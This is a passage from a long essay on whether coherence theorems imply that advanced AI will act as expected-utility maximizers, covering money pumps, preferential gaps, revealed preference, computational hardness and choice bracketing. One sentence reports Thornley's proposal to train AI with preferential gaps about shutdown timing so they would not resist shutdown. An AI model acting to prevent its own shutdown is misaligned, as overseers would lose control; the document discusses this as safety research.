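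The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage show which preferences fit expected utility, but they are not about losses or dominated strategies. "Dutch book" arguments are about sets of bets that guarantee a loss, but they restrict only an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest to supporting the coherence argument, because it shows that a policy is undominated if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities. But it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, which is a large part of what the coherence argument was supposed to prove.

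Money-pump arguments might fill this gap. In a 2022 book, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson gave such arguments for all four usual axioms. But his arguments for transitivity, continuity and independence assume completeness, so Thornley focuses on completeness.

Thornley's example is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone with no preference between them may not be indifferent, though completeness would require it. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her choose it, just as adding a dollar to one of two ten-dollar piles would make her choose that pile. If she still has no preference with the dollar added, she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and her preferences are incomplete.

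Omohundro defended completeness by arguing that a system may have to choose between any two outcomes. Thornley answers that it can choose arbitrarily without being indifferent. The test for indifference is whether adding a dollar to one of the outcomes would settle the choice.

In the money pump for completeness, the agent starts with the egg. She may swap it for the album, and then swap the album for the egg minus a dollar. She has no preference against either swap, so she might make both and end up a dollar poorer, but her preferences do not force her to. Thornley suggests that she never choose anything worse than an option she has already turned down. She would then keep the album after giving up the egg. This does not go against her preferences, because she does not prefer the egg minus a dollar to the album.

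Thornley proves that this holds in general if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance which trades it will be offered, and it can predict its own later choices. A commenter found a case that required a small change to the rule. Suppose the agent turns down a prize in favor of a better lottery, and the lottery comes out badly. The agent would be foolish to refuse a slightly smaller version of the prize because it had passed up the original. Thornley agreed, and limited the rule to cases where the agent has not learned the result of any gamble since turning down the earlier option.

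An agent with preferential gaps cannot be represented as an expected-utility maximizer, but this rule keeps it from pursuing a dominated strategy. If Thornley is right, the first premise is false. In 2024 he proposed a practical use for these gaps. He would train AI systems to have them between being shut down sooner and being shut down later, in the hope that the systems would not give up anything to prevent a shutdown.

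### The replies to Thornley

Many of the comments on Thornley's post were about its title. Several readers said that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is obviously a theorem about coherence. That may be a fair complaint about the title, but it does not support the premise.

Yudkowsky replied that he could exploit any gap by offering swaps in whichever direction would complete a money pump, since the agent would have no reason to object. Under Thornley's rule, however, the agent does have a reason to object. Yudkowsky then compared the argument to pointing at a rock, which nobody can exploit because it has no preferences. He asked for an example of a powerful agent doing something incoherent but not dominated.

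We can build an example from the egg and the album. Suppose there are two copies of the agent. The first has the egg and swaps it for the album. The second has the album, has never turned down an egg, and swaps the album for the egg minus a dollar. Both copies would choose the egg over the egg minus a dollar. These choices form a circle, so no utility function over the three outcomes fits them, but neither copy has ended up with anything worse than it could have had.

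Yet a trader who dealt with both copies would have made a dollar. If the copies work for the same owner, they end up with the same egg and album they started with, and a dollar less. Thornley's rule protects an agent only when it remembers its earlier choices, so a company that runs thousands of copies of an AI system would have to give them a shared memory or accept some losses of this kind. One commenter made the related point that the agent might have better uses for the memory needed to follow the rule.

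*Superintelligence isn't Approximated by a Rational Agent* gives a different, less convincing answer to Yudkowsky's challenge. It describes a scientist who searches for alien life without knowing whether the result will be a Nobel Prize or an invasion, and argues that the scientist therefore cannot rank the search coherently. But expected-utility theory is designed for options with uncertain results, and a utility function can also represent valuing the search for its own sake. Any particular probability of invasion may be hard to justify, but that does not make the scientist's preferences inconsistent.

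A more promising reply is that an agent who follows Thornley's rule will come to look like a maximizer. Each time it turns down an option, it commits to refusing anything worse than that option, and these commitments accumulate. Thornley grants that after enough varied choices the agent must act as if its preferences were complete, though he says this could take a very long time or never happen. Another commenter proposed that such an agent behaves as if it had picked a utility function at random at the start and stuck to it. Thornley thought this sounded right and knew of a similar theorem. Someone watching only one such agent might then be unable to tell it from an ordinary maximizer.

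Thornley also made a concession about transitivity. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C but has a preferential gap between A and C. Offered A or C, it might take C, pay a cent to trade up to B, and pay another to trade up to A, which it could have had for nothing. If it knows about all these trades beforehand, it can foresee paying for A and take A immediately instead. But Thornley said he had become less sure that we should assume this much foresight when predicting what advanced AI will do. Without that assumption, there may be reason to expect transitive preferences.

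One defender remarked that a powerful AI could obey the axioms everywhere except in some tiny matter that never comes up, and that nobody had denied this. Thornley replied that his point was different: an agent with preferential gaps that follows his rule is safe from money pumps for completeness even in principle, so it has no reason to fill the gaps to avoid them. Preferential gaps therefore seem to fall under the exception in Yudkowsky's careful version for inconsistencies that do no damage, and an agent could have a great many of them. Such an agent might behave quite differently from a maximizer.

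### Is it worth becoming unexploitable?

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, examines both premises. He sets aside whether an AI would calculate expected utilities, because for prediction it is enough that the AI acts as if it did.

Bales's main objection to the first premise concerns continuity. An AI that regards some outcome as infinitely bad would pay a cent to avoid a 10% risk of it, a 0.01% risk, or any smaller risk. This violates continuity and may seem excessive, but the AI gets something it values for its cent, so it has not suffered a guaranteed loss. An AI could therefore avoid every guaranteed loss and still not be an expected-utility maximizer. Bales thinks we might assume continuity anyway to keep our models simple, or use a theory that does without it. Unlike Thornley, he suspects that the money pump for completeness works when the aim is to predict behavior.

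His case against the second premise is that complete protection from exploitation may not be worth what it takes to achieve. A weakness matters only if it is likely to cause losses, and an adversary can exploit it only if they know about it and have the means. An adversary who cannot use a money pump can still use fraud, force, or better knowledge of the stock market, and obeying the axioms does not protect against any of these. Developers might protect an AI's money more effectively by teaching it about finance than by removing the last few inconsistencies from its preferences.

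An AI might even have a reason to leave inconsistencies in place. Suppose an AI that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A is designing a successor. To make the successor's preferences transitive, it has to drop or reverse one of these three. If the successor prefers A to C, it will sometimes give up resources to get A instead of C, which the original AI would see as giving up resources for the worse option.

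Bales also points to successful institutions that have circular preferences. Suppose a company's board has three members. Alice and Bob prefer plan X to plan Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. By majority vote, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Companies face strong competition, but many of their boards still vote this way. Democracies can produce similar circles when one government replaces another.

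These examples show that an organization can do well with circular preferences, but they don't show that it keeps returning to options it has rejected. Many organizations bar members from reintroducing a motion that the same meeting has rejected. A board with this rule cannot return to plan X after voting it down, even if a majority would prefer it. The rule is very similar to Thornley's, and an AI could be kept from cycling in the same way.

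Bales mentions evidence that humans violate the axioms more than many other animals do. A more intelligent agent can have preferences about finer details, which gives it more opportunities to be inconsistent. He regards this as suggestive at best.

Bales expects optimization to push AI toward behaving like a maximizer, but not all the way, and to push hardest in common situations and where exploitation is a serious risk. This is close to what Yudkowsky claimed, and Bales acknowledges that Yudkowsky's views are more nuanced than the argument he refutes, but they still disagree about how far the push will go. Bales adds that we learn little from the prediction unless we know something about the AI's utility function, because any behavior fits some utility function.

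### What the hardness results change

Bales accepts the argument of Bossaerts and van Rooij and their colleagues that even behaving as if one maximized expected utility can be intractable, but he does not think this settles the matter. An agent can maximize with little computation if it describes the world in coarse enough terms, as a shopper might by rounding every price to the nearest dollar, though it loses some detail. It can also use a fast method that comes close to the maximum, but for some problems no fast method does so on every input unless P = NP.

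So the hardness results refute the claim that a capable AI will make the best choice from every possible menu. Omohundro had already qualified this claim, and Yudkowsky had given it up. The results don't refute Yudkowsky's version, because a problem that is hard for the AI is usually hard for the observer too. When the greedy shopper spends $9 of her $10, anyone can see a better bundle, so we should expect an optimized agent to find it. If she faces thousands of goods with 30-digit prices, she may well miss the best bundle, but we couldn't point it out to her either. The exception is someone who wrote the price list around a bundle chosen beforehand, and so knows the answer without searching.

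The results do weaken the inference from "we cannot predict any specific violation" to "we should treat the agent as coherent". If P ≠ NP, we know that every fast agent falls short of the maximum on some menus, even if we can't say which, much as the insurer knows that some of its customers will crash. How much this matters depends on how often such menus come up and how much the agent loses on them. For the shopper, a fast method can keep the loss below 1% on every menu. In Liu's umbrella problem, no fast deterministic rule can guarantee much more than 60% of the attainable utility after every forecast. We can't learn from complexity theory which of these problems an AI's most important decisions will resemble.

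## Whether any utility function will do

The proof that no fast shopper can always buy the best bundle used a utility function fixed in advance, in which each good was worth its price. The coherence argument predicts only that an AI's choices will fit some utility function. Friedman and Savage also looked for a function that would fit the evidence. If any function will do, the hardness results may no longer be an obstacle.

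### An easy function for every shopping list

Federico Echenique, Daniel Golovin and Adam Wierman raised this possibility in *A revealed preference approach to computational complexity in economics* (2011). Hardness results assume explicit utility functions, but the economic theory of the consumer assumes only that some utility function fits what people buy. According to the summary in *Complexity and economics* (2011), they proved that if a consumer's behavior fits any utility function, it fits one that is easy to maximize on every budget.

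The data are a finite list of shopping trips, with the prices, budget and purchase for each. A utility function fits the list if, on every trip, no bundle the shopper could afford had higher utility than the one she bought. This condition alone doesn't exclude any list. The survey *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (2024) points out that a function giving every bundle the same utility fits any list. We can rule out such functions by requiring utility to increase with the amount of each good.

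Take a shopper who buys only apples and loaves of bread, in whole units.

| | Price of an apple | Price of a loaf | Budget | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $1 | $2 | $8 | 4 apples, 2 loaves |
| Tuesday | $2 | $1 | $10 | 2 apples, 6 loaves |

On Tuesday she could have bought Monday's bundle again for exactly $10, so she must like Tuesday's bundle at least as much. On Monday, Tuesday's bundle would have cost $14, which she didn't have, so her choice that day doesn't conflict with this preference.

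Her purchases could have conflicted. Suppose she had spent Tuesday's $10 on five apples. On Monday she could have bought five apples and had $3 left to buy more, but she bought four apples and two loaves, so she preferred those to five apples. On Tuesday she could have afforded four apples and two loaves but chose five apples. No increasing utility function fits both choices.

One way to build an easy function for the purchases in the table is to rank Tuesday's bundle above Monday's. On any new budget, the shopper buys Tuesday's bundle if she can afford it, and otherwise Monday's. She spends any money left over, or all her money if she can afford neither bundle, on as many apples as possible and then on loaves.

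This rule reproduces both purchases and maximizes an increasing utility function. The function ranks bundles that contain Tuesday's purchase highest, then those that contain only Monday's, then all others, and breaks ties by the number of apples and then the number of loaves. It is odd, since one extra apple can outweigh any number of loaves, but neither purchase is evidence against it.

The same method works for longer lists. For each past trip, we ranked what the shopper bought above every other bundle on the list that she could have afforded that day. So she couldn't have afforded any higher-ranked bundle, or a bundle containing one, since that would cost at least as much. Setting ties aside, the rule therefore picks exactly what she bought on every trip.

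It is also fast. With 1,000 past trips and 40,000 goods, the shopper has to work out the cost of 1,000 bundles, which takes at most 40 million multiplications, and then go through the goods once. *A Revealed Preference Approach to Computational Complexity in Economics* (2010), the working paper behind the published result, states that the shopper can maximize the function in "strongly polynomial time", which means that the number of arithmetic steps doesn't grow with the number of digits in the prices. This method would therefore still work with the 30-digit prices that made the table-filling method break down.

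Economists already had a suitable utility function for goods that people can buy in any quantity, such as flour. Sydney Afriat showed in the 1960s that if a finite list of purchases fits any increasing utility function, it also fits one made of flat pieces, in which each extra unit of a good adds no more utility than the last. Linear programming can maximize such a function, just as it solves Simon's diet problem. Maximizing is harder when goods come only in whole units, because the task then includes the knapsack problem.

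### Fitting past choices and predicting new ones

None of this makes subset-sum easy. Imagine a shopper who values goods at fixed amounts and finds the best bundle on 1,000 budgets where doing so is very hard. We can build a utility function that is easy to maximize and fits all 1,000 purchases. But on the next hard budget, maximizing it gives an old bundle with some extras, and she will probably buy something better. We can add her new purchase to the list and build another easy function, but it will probably fail on the budget after that. We can do this for any finite list of her purchases, but if P ≠ NP, no single easy function works for all her budgets.

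Zadimoghaddam and Roth (2012), in *Efficiently Learning from Revealed Preference*, draw the same distinction between explaining purchases and predicting them. They note that a function built from a list of purchases is about as long as the list, so it tends to overfit. They also argue that a function that is easy to maximize cannot predict a shopper who maximizes an intractable one, because it would then give us a fast way to compute her choices. I would add that this holds only if her choices are hard to compute for the budgets she faces. If they are easy to compute for nearly all of those budgets, a function that is easy to maximize may predict her very well.

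Requiring only that some increasing utility function fit the shopper's purchases also predicts little. Suppose that on Wednesday apples and loaves cost $1 each and our shopper has $9. She can spend it all in ten ways, from nine apples to nine loaves. Her earlier purchases rule out only two of these, nine loaves and one apple with eight loaves, because she could have bought either on Tuesday but took two apples and six loaves, which would cost only $8 on Wednesday. Each of the other eight, together with her earlier purchases, fits some increasing utility function. The function we built predicts three apples and six loaves, but we have no reason to trust it over the functions that predict the other seven.

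More data would not reliably narrow this range. In 2006 Eyal Beigman and Rakesh Vohra proved that if all increasing utility functions are allowed, no method can guarantee useful predictions from a finite number of purchases, even with unlimited computing power, because the purchases provide too little information.

To predict, we have to restrict the functions in advance. Zadimoghaddam and Roth show how this works when each good has a fixed value per unit and the shopper can buy fractions of a unit. If she buys all the available units of a $6 good and none of a $3 good, a unit of the first must be worth at least twice as much to her as a unit of the second. Each purchase narrows the possible ratios between the values of two goods. Their method predicts most new purchases correctly after it has seen enough of them, provided the new prices and budgets come from the same source as the old ones.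 The number of purchases required grows roughly with the square of the number of goods.

When the shopper can buy fractions of a unit, she can get the best bundle by buying whatever gives the most value per dollar until her money runs out, and an observer who knows her values can do the same calculation. If she has to buy whole units, an observer could know all her values and still be unable to work out what a perfect maximizer would buy.

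### How far the theorem reaches

Echenique, Golovin and Wierman wrote in 2010 that computational constraints have "no empirical consequences whatsoever" for consumer choice theory. That is correct if the theory claims only that some increasing utility function fits a finite list of purchases, because nobody could use such a list to show that a consumer must have solved an intractable problem.

Choosing a utility function to fit the behavior doesn't help a theory that already specifies the function. In Murawski and Bossaerts's knapsack experiment, the specified function was the money that volunteers could earn. Some of them found the best knapsack once and then packed a worse one from the same items, so no utility function that increases with their earnings fits both attempts. Assuming they were indifferent between the two knapsacks would explain both attempts, but only in the way that giving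 every bundle the same utility explains any choice.

The theorem also requires the list to be finite. Suppose we knew what an agent would choose from every possible budget. Any function that fitted all these choices would be at least as hard to maximize as the choices were to make, because finding its maximum would mean finding the agent's choice. So we could no longer replace a hard function with an easy one. This matters for AI because a program determines what a system would do even in situations it has never encountered. An easy function might fit a few observed choices without fitting everything the program would do.

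The theorem also doesn't cover choice under risk. Its shopper knows exactly what she will get, so the independence axiom never applies. Modibo Camara has proved results for the harder case where the options are gambles, and there the combination of coherence and limited computing does have consequences for behavior.

### When observed choices have no possible continuation

An easy utility function can at least be applied to menus that the agent has not faced yet. De Clippel and Rozen (2020) show in *Bounded Rationality and Limited Datasets* that several theories of limited agents can fit an agent's observed choices without being applicable to new menus.

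In one of these theories, the agent has limited attention. It ranks all the options but notices only some of those on the menu, and picks the best one it notices. The theory also assumes that removing an option the agent had not noticed does not change which options it notices. The following example, adapted from de Clippel and Rozen, has five options and six observed choices.

| Menu | Choice |
|---|---|
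| A, D | D |
| D, E | E |
| A, B, C | C |
| A, C, D | A |
| B, C, D | B |
| B, D, E | D |

The theory fits if we look only at these six menus. We can rank the options from best to worst as A, C, D, B, E and suppose that the agent notices the option it chose and every option ranked below it. The condition about removing options holds for every pair of menus in the table.

But the agent could not follow this theory on the menu of B and C, because it would have to choose each over the other. Removing C from the menu of A, C and D changes the choice from A to D, so the agent must have noticed C there and preferred A. Likewise, removing B from the menu of B, D and E changes the choice from D to E, so the agent must have noticed B and preferred D. The agent chose C from A, B and C although it prefers A, so it cannot have noticed A, and it should still choose C when only B and C remain. It chose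 B from B, C and D although it prefers D, so it cannot have noticed D, and it should still choose B when only B and C remain.

De Clippel and Rozen found that earlier tests of such theories checked only the observed menus, so they could accept a theory that no complete pattern of choices satisfies. Ordinary maximization does not have this problem, because a ranking that explains the observed choices also determines a choice from every other menu.

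One response to the hardness results is to weaken the as-if claim and say that a limited agent maximizes utility over the options it notices, or over a shortlist. To test this, we need to find a ranking that fits the agent's past choices and also check that it could go on choosing that way. There are usually too many menus to observe its choice from each one. De Clippel and Rozen give simple tests for some theories but prove that for others it is NP-hard to decide whether a set of choices is consistent with the theory, so the observer can face a computationally hard problem as well as the agent.

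### Utility functions over whole histories

The shopper's utility depended only on what she took home. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in 2018 that the coherence argument doesn't limit an AI's utility function in this way. The function could depend on the whole history of the world, including everything the AI has done.

If we can assign any utility to any complete history, then any behavior maximizes some utility function. A robot that lies on the floor and twitches left or right at each of three moments has eight possible histories. If it twitches left, right, right, we can assign a utility of 1 to that history and 0 to the other seven, so the robot has maximized utility. Had it twitched right, right, left, we would have assigned the 1 to that history instead. The same construction works for a policy, a rule that gives an action for every possible past. A history gets 1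 if every action in it is the one the policy prescribes, and 0 otherwise.

No complexity result can refute such a description. However poor a program's choices may seem, it maximizes the function that rewards doing what the program does, and maximizing that function takes no longer than running the program. Even the shopper who leaves a dollar unspent is maximizing a function of this kind. But we can write the function down only if we already know what the agent does. After watching the robot twitch three times, we still can't predict what it will do next, because one function that fits those twitches rewards a fourth twitch to the left and another rewards a fourth twitch to the right.

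If any utility function will do, the examples of money pumps also no longer show exploitation. The traveler who pays for taxis from Berkeley back to Berkeley may like the tour. Grace, writing in AI Impacts, compares this to a tourist who pays to fly to Paris and back, whom the airline has not exploited.

Shah objected to inferring from the utility theorems alone that a highly intelligent AI will be goal-directed, meaning that it consistently does what makes certain favored outcomes more likely. He did not conclude that AI systems would lack goals. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* accepts his objection. Any behavior is consistent with coherence, so coherence cannot logically require goal-directed behavior unless all behavior counts as goal-directed.

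In 2019 Richard Ngo, who studies AI safety, examined an obvious fix, which is to let utility depend only on the state of the world at a single moment. No utility function would then fit the traveler's choices, because Berkeley cannot be both better and worse than San Jose. But this restriction also rules out sensible goals. Suppose a writer wants at least one person to read her book every year for a thousand years. No snapshot of the world contains enough information to tell whether she has succeeded, since the evidence from earlier years may be lost or forged. Similarly, a pianist who wants to play a whole piece cares about more than playing the last note.

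The repair also fails if we apply it strictly. The traveler who returns to Berkeley is a little older and remembers the trip, so the world is in a slightly different state, and her choices still need not form a circle. To say that she is back where she started, we have to decide that her age and memories don't matter. Ngo doubted that we could derive this decision from any formal definition of coherence, so he preferred to speak of goal-directedness, which is openly a matter of judgment.

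### Two ways to put content back

Defenders of the coherence argument reply that they meant utility to apply to outcomes, such as where the traveler ends up and how much money she has left, rather than to arbitrary histories. We can make this more precise by counting histories as the same outcome when nobody involved in building or using the AI would care about the difference. If people care only about whether the floor is clean and how much charge the battery has, the robot's eight sequences of twitches count as one outcome, provided they use the same amount of charge. No utility function over outcomes can then favor the sequence that happened over the other seven. If lying still would leave the floor just as clean and the battery fuller, the twitching wastes charge.

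This seems a fair account of what most people had in mind. But the list of relevant outcomes has to come from facts about how people build AI, for example that they train it with rewards for results, because the utility theorems don't provide one. That premise is plausible, but someone who doubts it can accept every theorem and still reject the conclusion.

Every object perfectly maximizes the utility function that assigns 1 to what it actually does, so *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* focuses on whether modeling something as a maximizer is a good idea, rather than whether it is possible. Stating this function for the twitching robot means listing its twitches. But we can say in a few words that a strong chess program tries to checkmate its opponent, and use this to predict that it will win a game we have not seen. If describing an agent as a maximizer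 is useful in this way, its behavior will also seem goal-directed to us.

Grace argues, against Shah, that an agent may look coherent without being coherent. She imagines an assistant that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It then accepts a $7 upgrade that adds morning classes, and later a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. Its owner now pays $6 and can't go to the morning classes. The assistant could still look coherent if we said that it wanted exactly this sequence of deals. But suppose it has only three preferences, which it weighs differently each time: for its owner to have a membership, a better membership and more money. Then it has wasted a dollar a week by its own standards, and has a reason to change.

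Grace describes two couples in parked cars to show that similar behavior can have different causes. The first couple is happy to sit there. The second is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea, but we expect them to settle their argument eventually and drive off.

She also guesses that an agent that sometimes trades a red ball for ten blue ones and sometimes for fifteen is more likely to settle on a fixed rate, say twelve, than to develop a desire for one peculiar sequence of trades. It will then waste less and get more of what it already wanted. So although coherence permits twitching, pressure toward coherence should make goal-directed behavior more common. Grace does not know how strong this pressure is. She notes that it has not made humans consistent about Allais's gambles, and that it may not apply at all to a system that has nothing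 like preferences. Her argument therefore starts from an agent that already cares about something, at least weakly, and does not answer Shah's objection to deriving goals from intelligence alone.

### What each restriction costs

Both replies give up some of the as-if view's protection against complexity results. Grace's reply requires the agent to have internal preferences that can conflict even when its behavior fits some utility function. On the behaviorist reading, utility only summarizes choices, so an agent whose choices fit a function has no further conflict to resolve. A defender can't consistently use that reading to say that the agent has nothing to compute and also use Grace's reply to say that the agent will change. If the assistant really wants to save its owner money, we can ask whether it can find the cheapest deal, which could be an intractable problem with enough memberships,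 discounts and conditions.

Restricting utility to outcomes has a similar effect. Suppose we decide that only money and location matter, but leave open how much the agent values each place. Its choices can now conflict with one another, so evidence could refute the claim that it maximizes utility. If we also assign each place a value, we can predict the agent's route, but choosing the best route through many places may be as hard as the travelling-salesman problem. In general, keeping more freedom in choosing the utility function makes the as-if claim safer from complexity results but less useful for prediction.

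We can choose a utility function to fit an agent's behavior and still make useful predictions, if we settle on the function early and test it on new choices. For example, the greedy shopper's purchases fit a function in which each good has twice the utility of the next cheaper one. Someone who guessed this after watching her spend $10 could predict what she would buy with any other budget at the same prices. A function we had to rebuild after every purchase would be much less useful. This one works because it is easy to maximize with the rule she uses. If P ≠ NP, a fast agent's choices cannot fit a function that is intractable to maximize on the full range of menus it may face. So even when we choose the function to fit the agent's behavior, limits on computing restrict which functions can fit.

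## Whether choices can be both coherent and tractable

Limits on computing restrict which utility functions can fit a fast agent's choices. In *Computationally Tractable Choice*, Camara (2021) studies an agent that makes many decisions at once, each among gambles. He shows that if P ≠ NP, and the agent is fast and obeys the axioms, then in an important class of cases it must make each decision without regard to the others. Economists and psychologists call this choice bracketing, and people do it even when it plainly costs them money.

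### Two decisions on one page

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, gave 150 students two decisions together and asked them to look at both before choosing.

| Decision | Option | Share who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: a sure gain of $240 | 84% |
| 1 | B: a 25% chance to gain $1,000, otherwise nothing | 16% |
| 2 | C: a sure loss of $750 | 13% |
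| 2 | D: a 75% chance to lose $1,000, otherwise nothing | 87% |

Most students (73%) chose A and D, and only 3% chose B and C. But A and D together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. B and C together give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is the same gamble with $10 added to each outcome. When Tversky and Kahneman offered another 86 people a choice between the two combined gambles, all of them chose B and C.

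The pattern also appears when the money is real, though less strongly. In *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009) repeated the experiment in a laboratory with stakes of a few pounds, and 28% of participants took A and D. Nobody in the laboratory did so when the four combinations appeared as a single choice. From all their data, they estimated that people make about 89% of such decisions separately.

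Two decisions with two options each have only four combinations, which anyone can add up, but forty such decisions have more than a trillion. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people choosing a portfolio of investments would need a computer to combine their decisions, and Camara's results concern what a computer could do.

### Many decisions at once

In Camara's model, an outcome is a vector, or list of numbers, x = (x₁, …, xₙ). For an investor, x₁ might be the income from the first stock and x₂ the income from the second. A gamble yields a random vector whose components may be correlated, as when a recession lowers the income from many stocks at once.

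The agent must be able to choose from two kinds of menu. A binary menu offers two gambles over whole vectors. A product menu offers several options for each component, and the agent picks one for each, in any combination. Tversky and Kahneman's questionnaire was a product menu with two components. Product menus are short to write down but slow to search. With 40 components and two options for each, the description has 80 entries, but there are about 1.1 trillion possible combinations.

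Camara assumes that the menu states what each gamble pays in each event. Without this assumption, a seller could make even a single choice intractable, for instance by offering shares that pay off if a trucking company can visit all its customers by a route of a certain length.

Here, choices are coherent if they maximize the expected value of some continuous utility function u, not specified beforehand, on every menu. They are tractable if a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can make them in polynomial time.

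An easy function fitted the consumer's finite list of purchases, but here u has to fit the agent's choices from every menu. Those menus include every pair of gambles, and the choices between pairs determine u completely, apart from its zero and unit. In an earlier example, one such comparison gave outcome B a utility of 0.7.

Camara's Theorem 1 adds an assumption of symmetry, which means that swapping two components makes no difference to the agent. An investor has symmetric preferences if she does not mind which stock pays her $300 and which pays her $100. If P ≠ NP, and choices are coherent, tractable and symmetric, the utility function must have the form

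u(x) = f(x₁) + f(x₂) + … + f(xₙ).

With such an additive function, expected utility is the sum of the expected values of f for the separate components. The agent can therefore choose the best option for each component separately, making 40 comparisons instead of searching through a trillion combinations. With any other symmetric function, the value of one component depends on the others, and if P ≠ NP, no fast method finds the best combination on every product menu.

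The difficulty comes entirely from risk. The agent has no budget to keep to, and choosing an option for one component never rules out an option for another. If the options were sure amounts of money, an agent that always wanted more would take the largest amount for each component.

### Why a cautious investor is in trouble

Suppose an investor cares only about her total income, and her utility is its square root. A stock that pays $100 adds 10 to her utility if her other stocks pay nothing. If they pay $100 in total, it adds only √200 − √100, or about 4.1. An additive function cannot reproduce this, because it assigns the stock's $100 the same value whatever the other stocks pay.

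For a sum of separate utilities to depend only on total income, an extra dollar must add the same utility however many dollars the investor already has. Her utility is then a straight line, which makes her risk neutral. She would find a coin toss for $1 million as good as $500,000 for sure. Theorem 1 therefore implies that an investor who cares only about total income and is not risk neutral cannot be both coherent and fast.

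*High-Dimensional Decision Theory* (Camara 2020), an earlier version of the work, describes an insurance company that accepts or rejects contracts from many clients. The payouts may all depend on how bad next summer's wildfires are. A cautious insurer would want to limit how many houses it covers in one valley. But if the insurer is coherent and fast and has symmetric preferences, it judges each contract as if it had no other clients.

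The investor could stay cautious about each stock separately by making f the square root. She would then be coherent and fast, but she would care about how her income was divided among the stocks as well as its total. Receiving $100 from each of two stocks would give her a utility of 20, while receiving $200 from one of them would give her a utility of about 14.

We can describe the students who took A and D in the same way. Let f(0) = 0, f($240) = 30, f($1,000) = 100, f(−$750) = −80 and f(−$1,000) = −100. The expected value of f is 30 for A and 25 for B, and −80 for C and −75 for D. A student with this f who takes A and D maximizes the expected value of f(x₁) + f(x₂), and violates none of the axioms as long as the outcomes are pairs of payments. If the outcomes are total amounts of money, the same choices are dominated. Whether they count as a mistake depends on whether the student cares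 about the two payments separately or about their sum.

Rabin and Weizsäcker prove that nearly anyone who makes each choice separately, a habit called narrow bracketing, can end up with a combination of choices that is worse than another she could have made. With independent gambles, she is safe from this only if adding a fixed sum to all of a gamble's payoffs never changes how much she would give up to avoid its risk. With correlated gambles, she is safe only if she is risk neutral. For example, suppose someone prefers $45 to a bet that pays $100 if a coin lands heads, and also prefers $45 to a bet that pays $100 if it lands tails. Offered both choices on the same toss, she takes $45 twice and gets $90, although the two bets together would have paid $100 for certain.

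### How gambles encode a puzzle

The proof of Theorem 1 is easiest to follow using the example of a person who can eat only one piece of fruit before the rest spoils. Her utility is 1 if she gets any fruit and 0 if she gets none. For each kind of fruit, she has to pick one of two gambles, and a single die roll decides all the gambles.

In the MAX 2-SAT problem, each condition on a list involves two true-or-false variables, as in "A is true or B is false". Finding the values that satisfy as many conditions as possible is NP-hard when the conditions can't all hold together.

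We can turn any such list into a product menu by using one kind of fruit for each variable and a die with one face for each condition. The person chooses between an "A true" gamble and an "A false" gamble, and likewise for the other variables. When the die lands on the face for "A is true or B is false", the "A true" gamble and the "B false" gamble each pay a piece of fruit, and their alternatives pay nothing. So she gets fruit exactly when her choices satisfy the condition that comes up. If there are 100 conditions and her choices satisfy 90, her expected utility is 0.9. If she could quickly find the best combination of gambles on every such menu, we could use her choices to solve MAX 2-SAT.

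Most utility functions also give some value to a second piece of fruit, and this construction doesn't work for them as it stands. If utility is the square of the total, a condition counts four times as much when her choices satisfy both parts of it as when they satisfy only one. Camara corrects for this by replacing each face with three, on which the gambles pay in different patterns, and by reducing some of the payments to about 0.82 of a piece. A satisfied condition then contributes 14/9 on average, whether her choices satisfy one part or both, and an unsatisfied condition contributes 6/9.

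A similar adjustment works for every symmetric function that is not additive. For any such function u, there are two amounts a and b for which u(a, a) + u(b, b) differs from u(a, b) + u(b, a), with the other components held fixed. This difference lets a pair of gambles encode a condition on two variables. For some functions, the menu encodes the problem of satisfying as few conditions as possible, which is also NP-hard.

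### When some decisions depend on others

Symmetry is plausible for income from stocks but not for groceries. Without symmetry, an agent can consider some decisions together and still choose quickly, as long as each group of decisions is small. In one of Camara's examples, a shopper groups her decisions into breakfast foods (cereal, milk and jam), napkins, meat, and fruit. She considers how well milk goes with cereal but ignores any connection between milk and apples.

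Many decisions can also depend on a single one. Someone deciding whether to live in Chicago or Los Angeles would want snow boots more in Chicago and gasoline more in Los Angeles. She can make a plan for each city, deciding about each product separately, and then compare the two plans. With 30 products and two options for each, this takes 61 comparisons, although there are more than two billion combinations of city and products. Camara calls such methods dynamic choice bracketing.

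To measure how much an agent's decisions interact, Camara draws a dot for each decision and connects two dots whenever the value of one decision depends on the other. We can then delete dots and merge connected ones until every remaining dot is connected to every other. The Hadwiger number is the largest number of dots that can remain. It is 3 for the shopper, because of her breakfast foods, and 2 for the person choosing a city, however many products she considers. If every decision interacts with every other, the Hadwiger number equals the number of decisions. A utility function is Hadwiger separable if its Hadwiger number grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of decisions.

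Camara's Theorem 2 is that coherent and tractable choices always come from a Hadwiger separable function, even if the agent can prepare in advance for menus of each length. But the proof assumes a version of the exponential-time hypothesis that allows for such preparation. This version is stronger than the original hypothesis, so the refutation of the original refutes it too.

A weaker result survives if NP-hard problems do not have compact programs for every input size, which most complexity theorists believe. On this assumption, a coherent and tractable agent cannot have a utility function whose Hadwiger number grows as fast as any fixed positive power of the number of decisions, such as its square root. This still excludes functions under which most decisions interact. Nobody now has a proof for functions whose Hadwiger number grows faster than the logarithm but more slowly than every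 such power.

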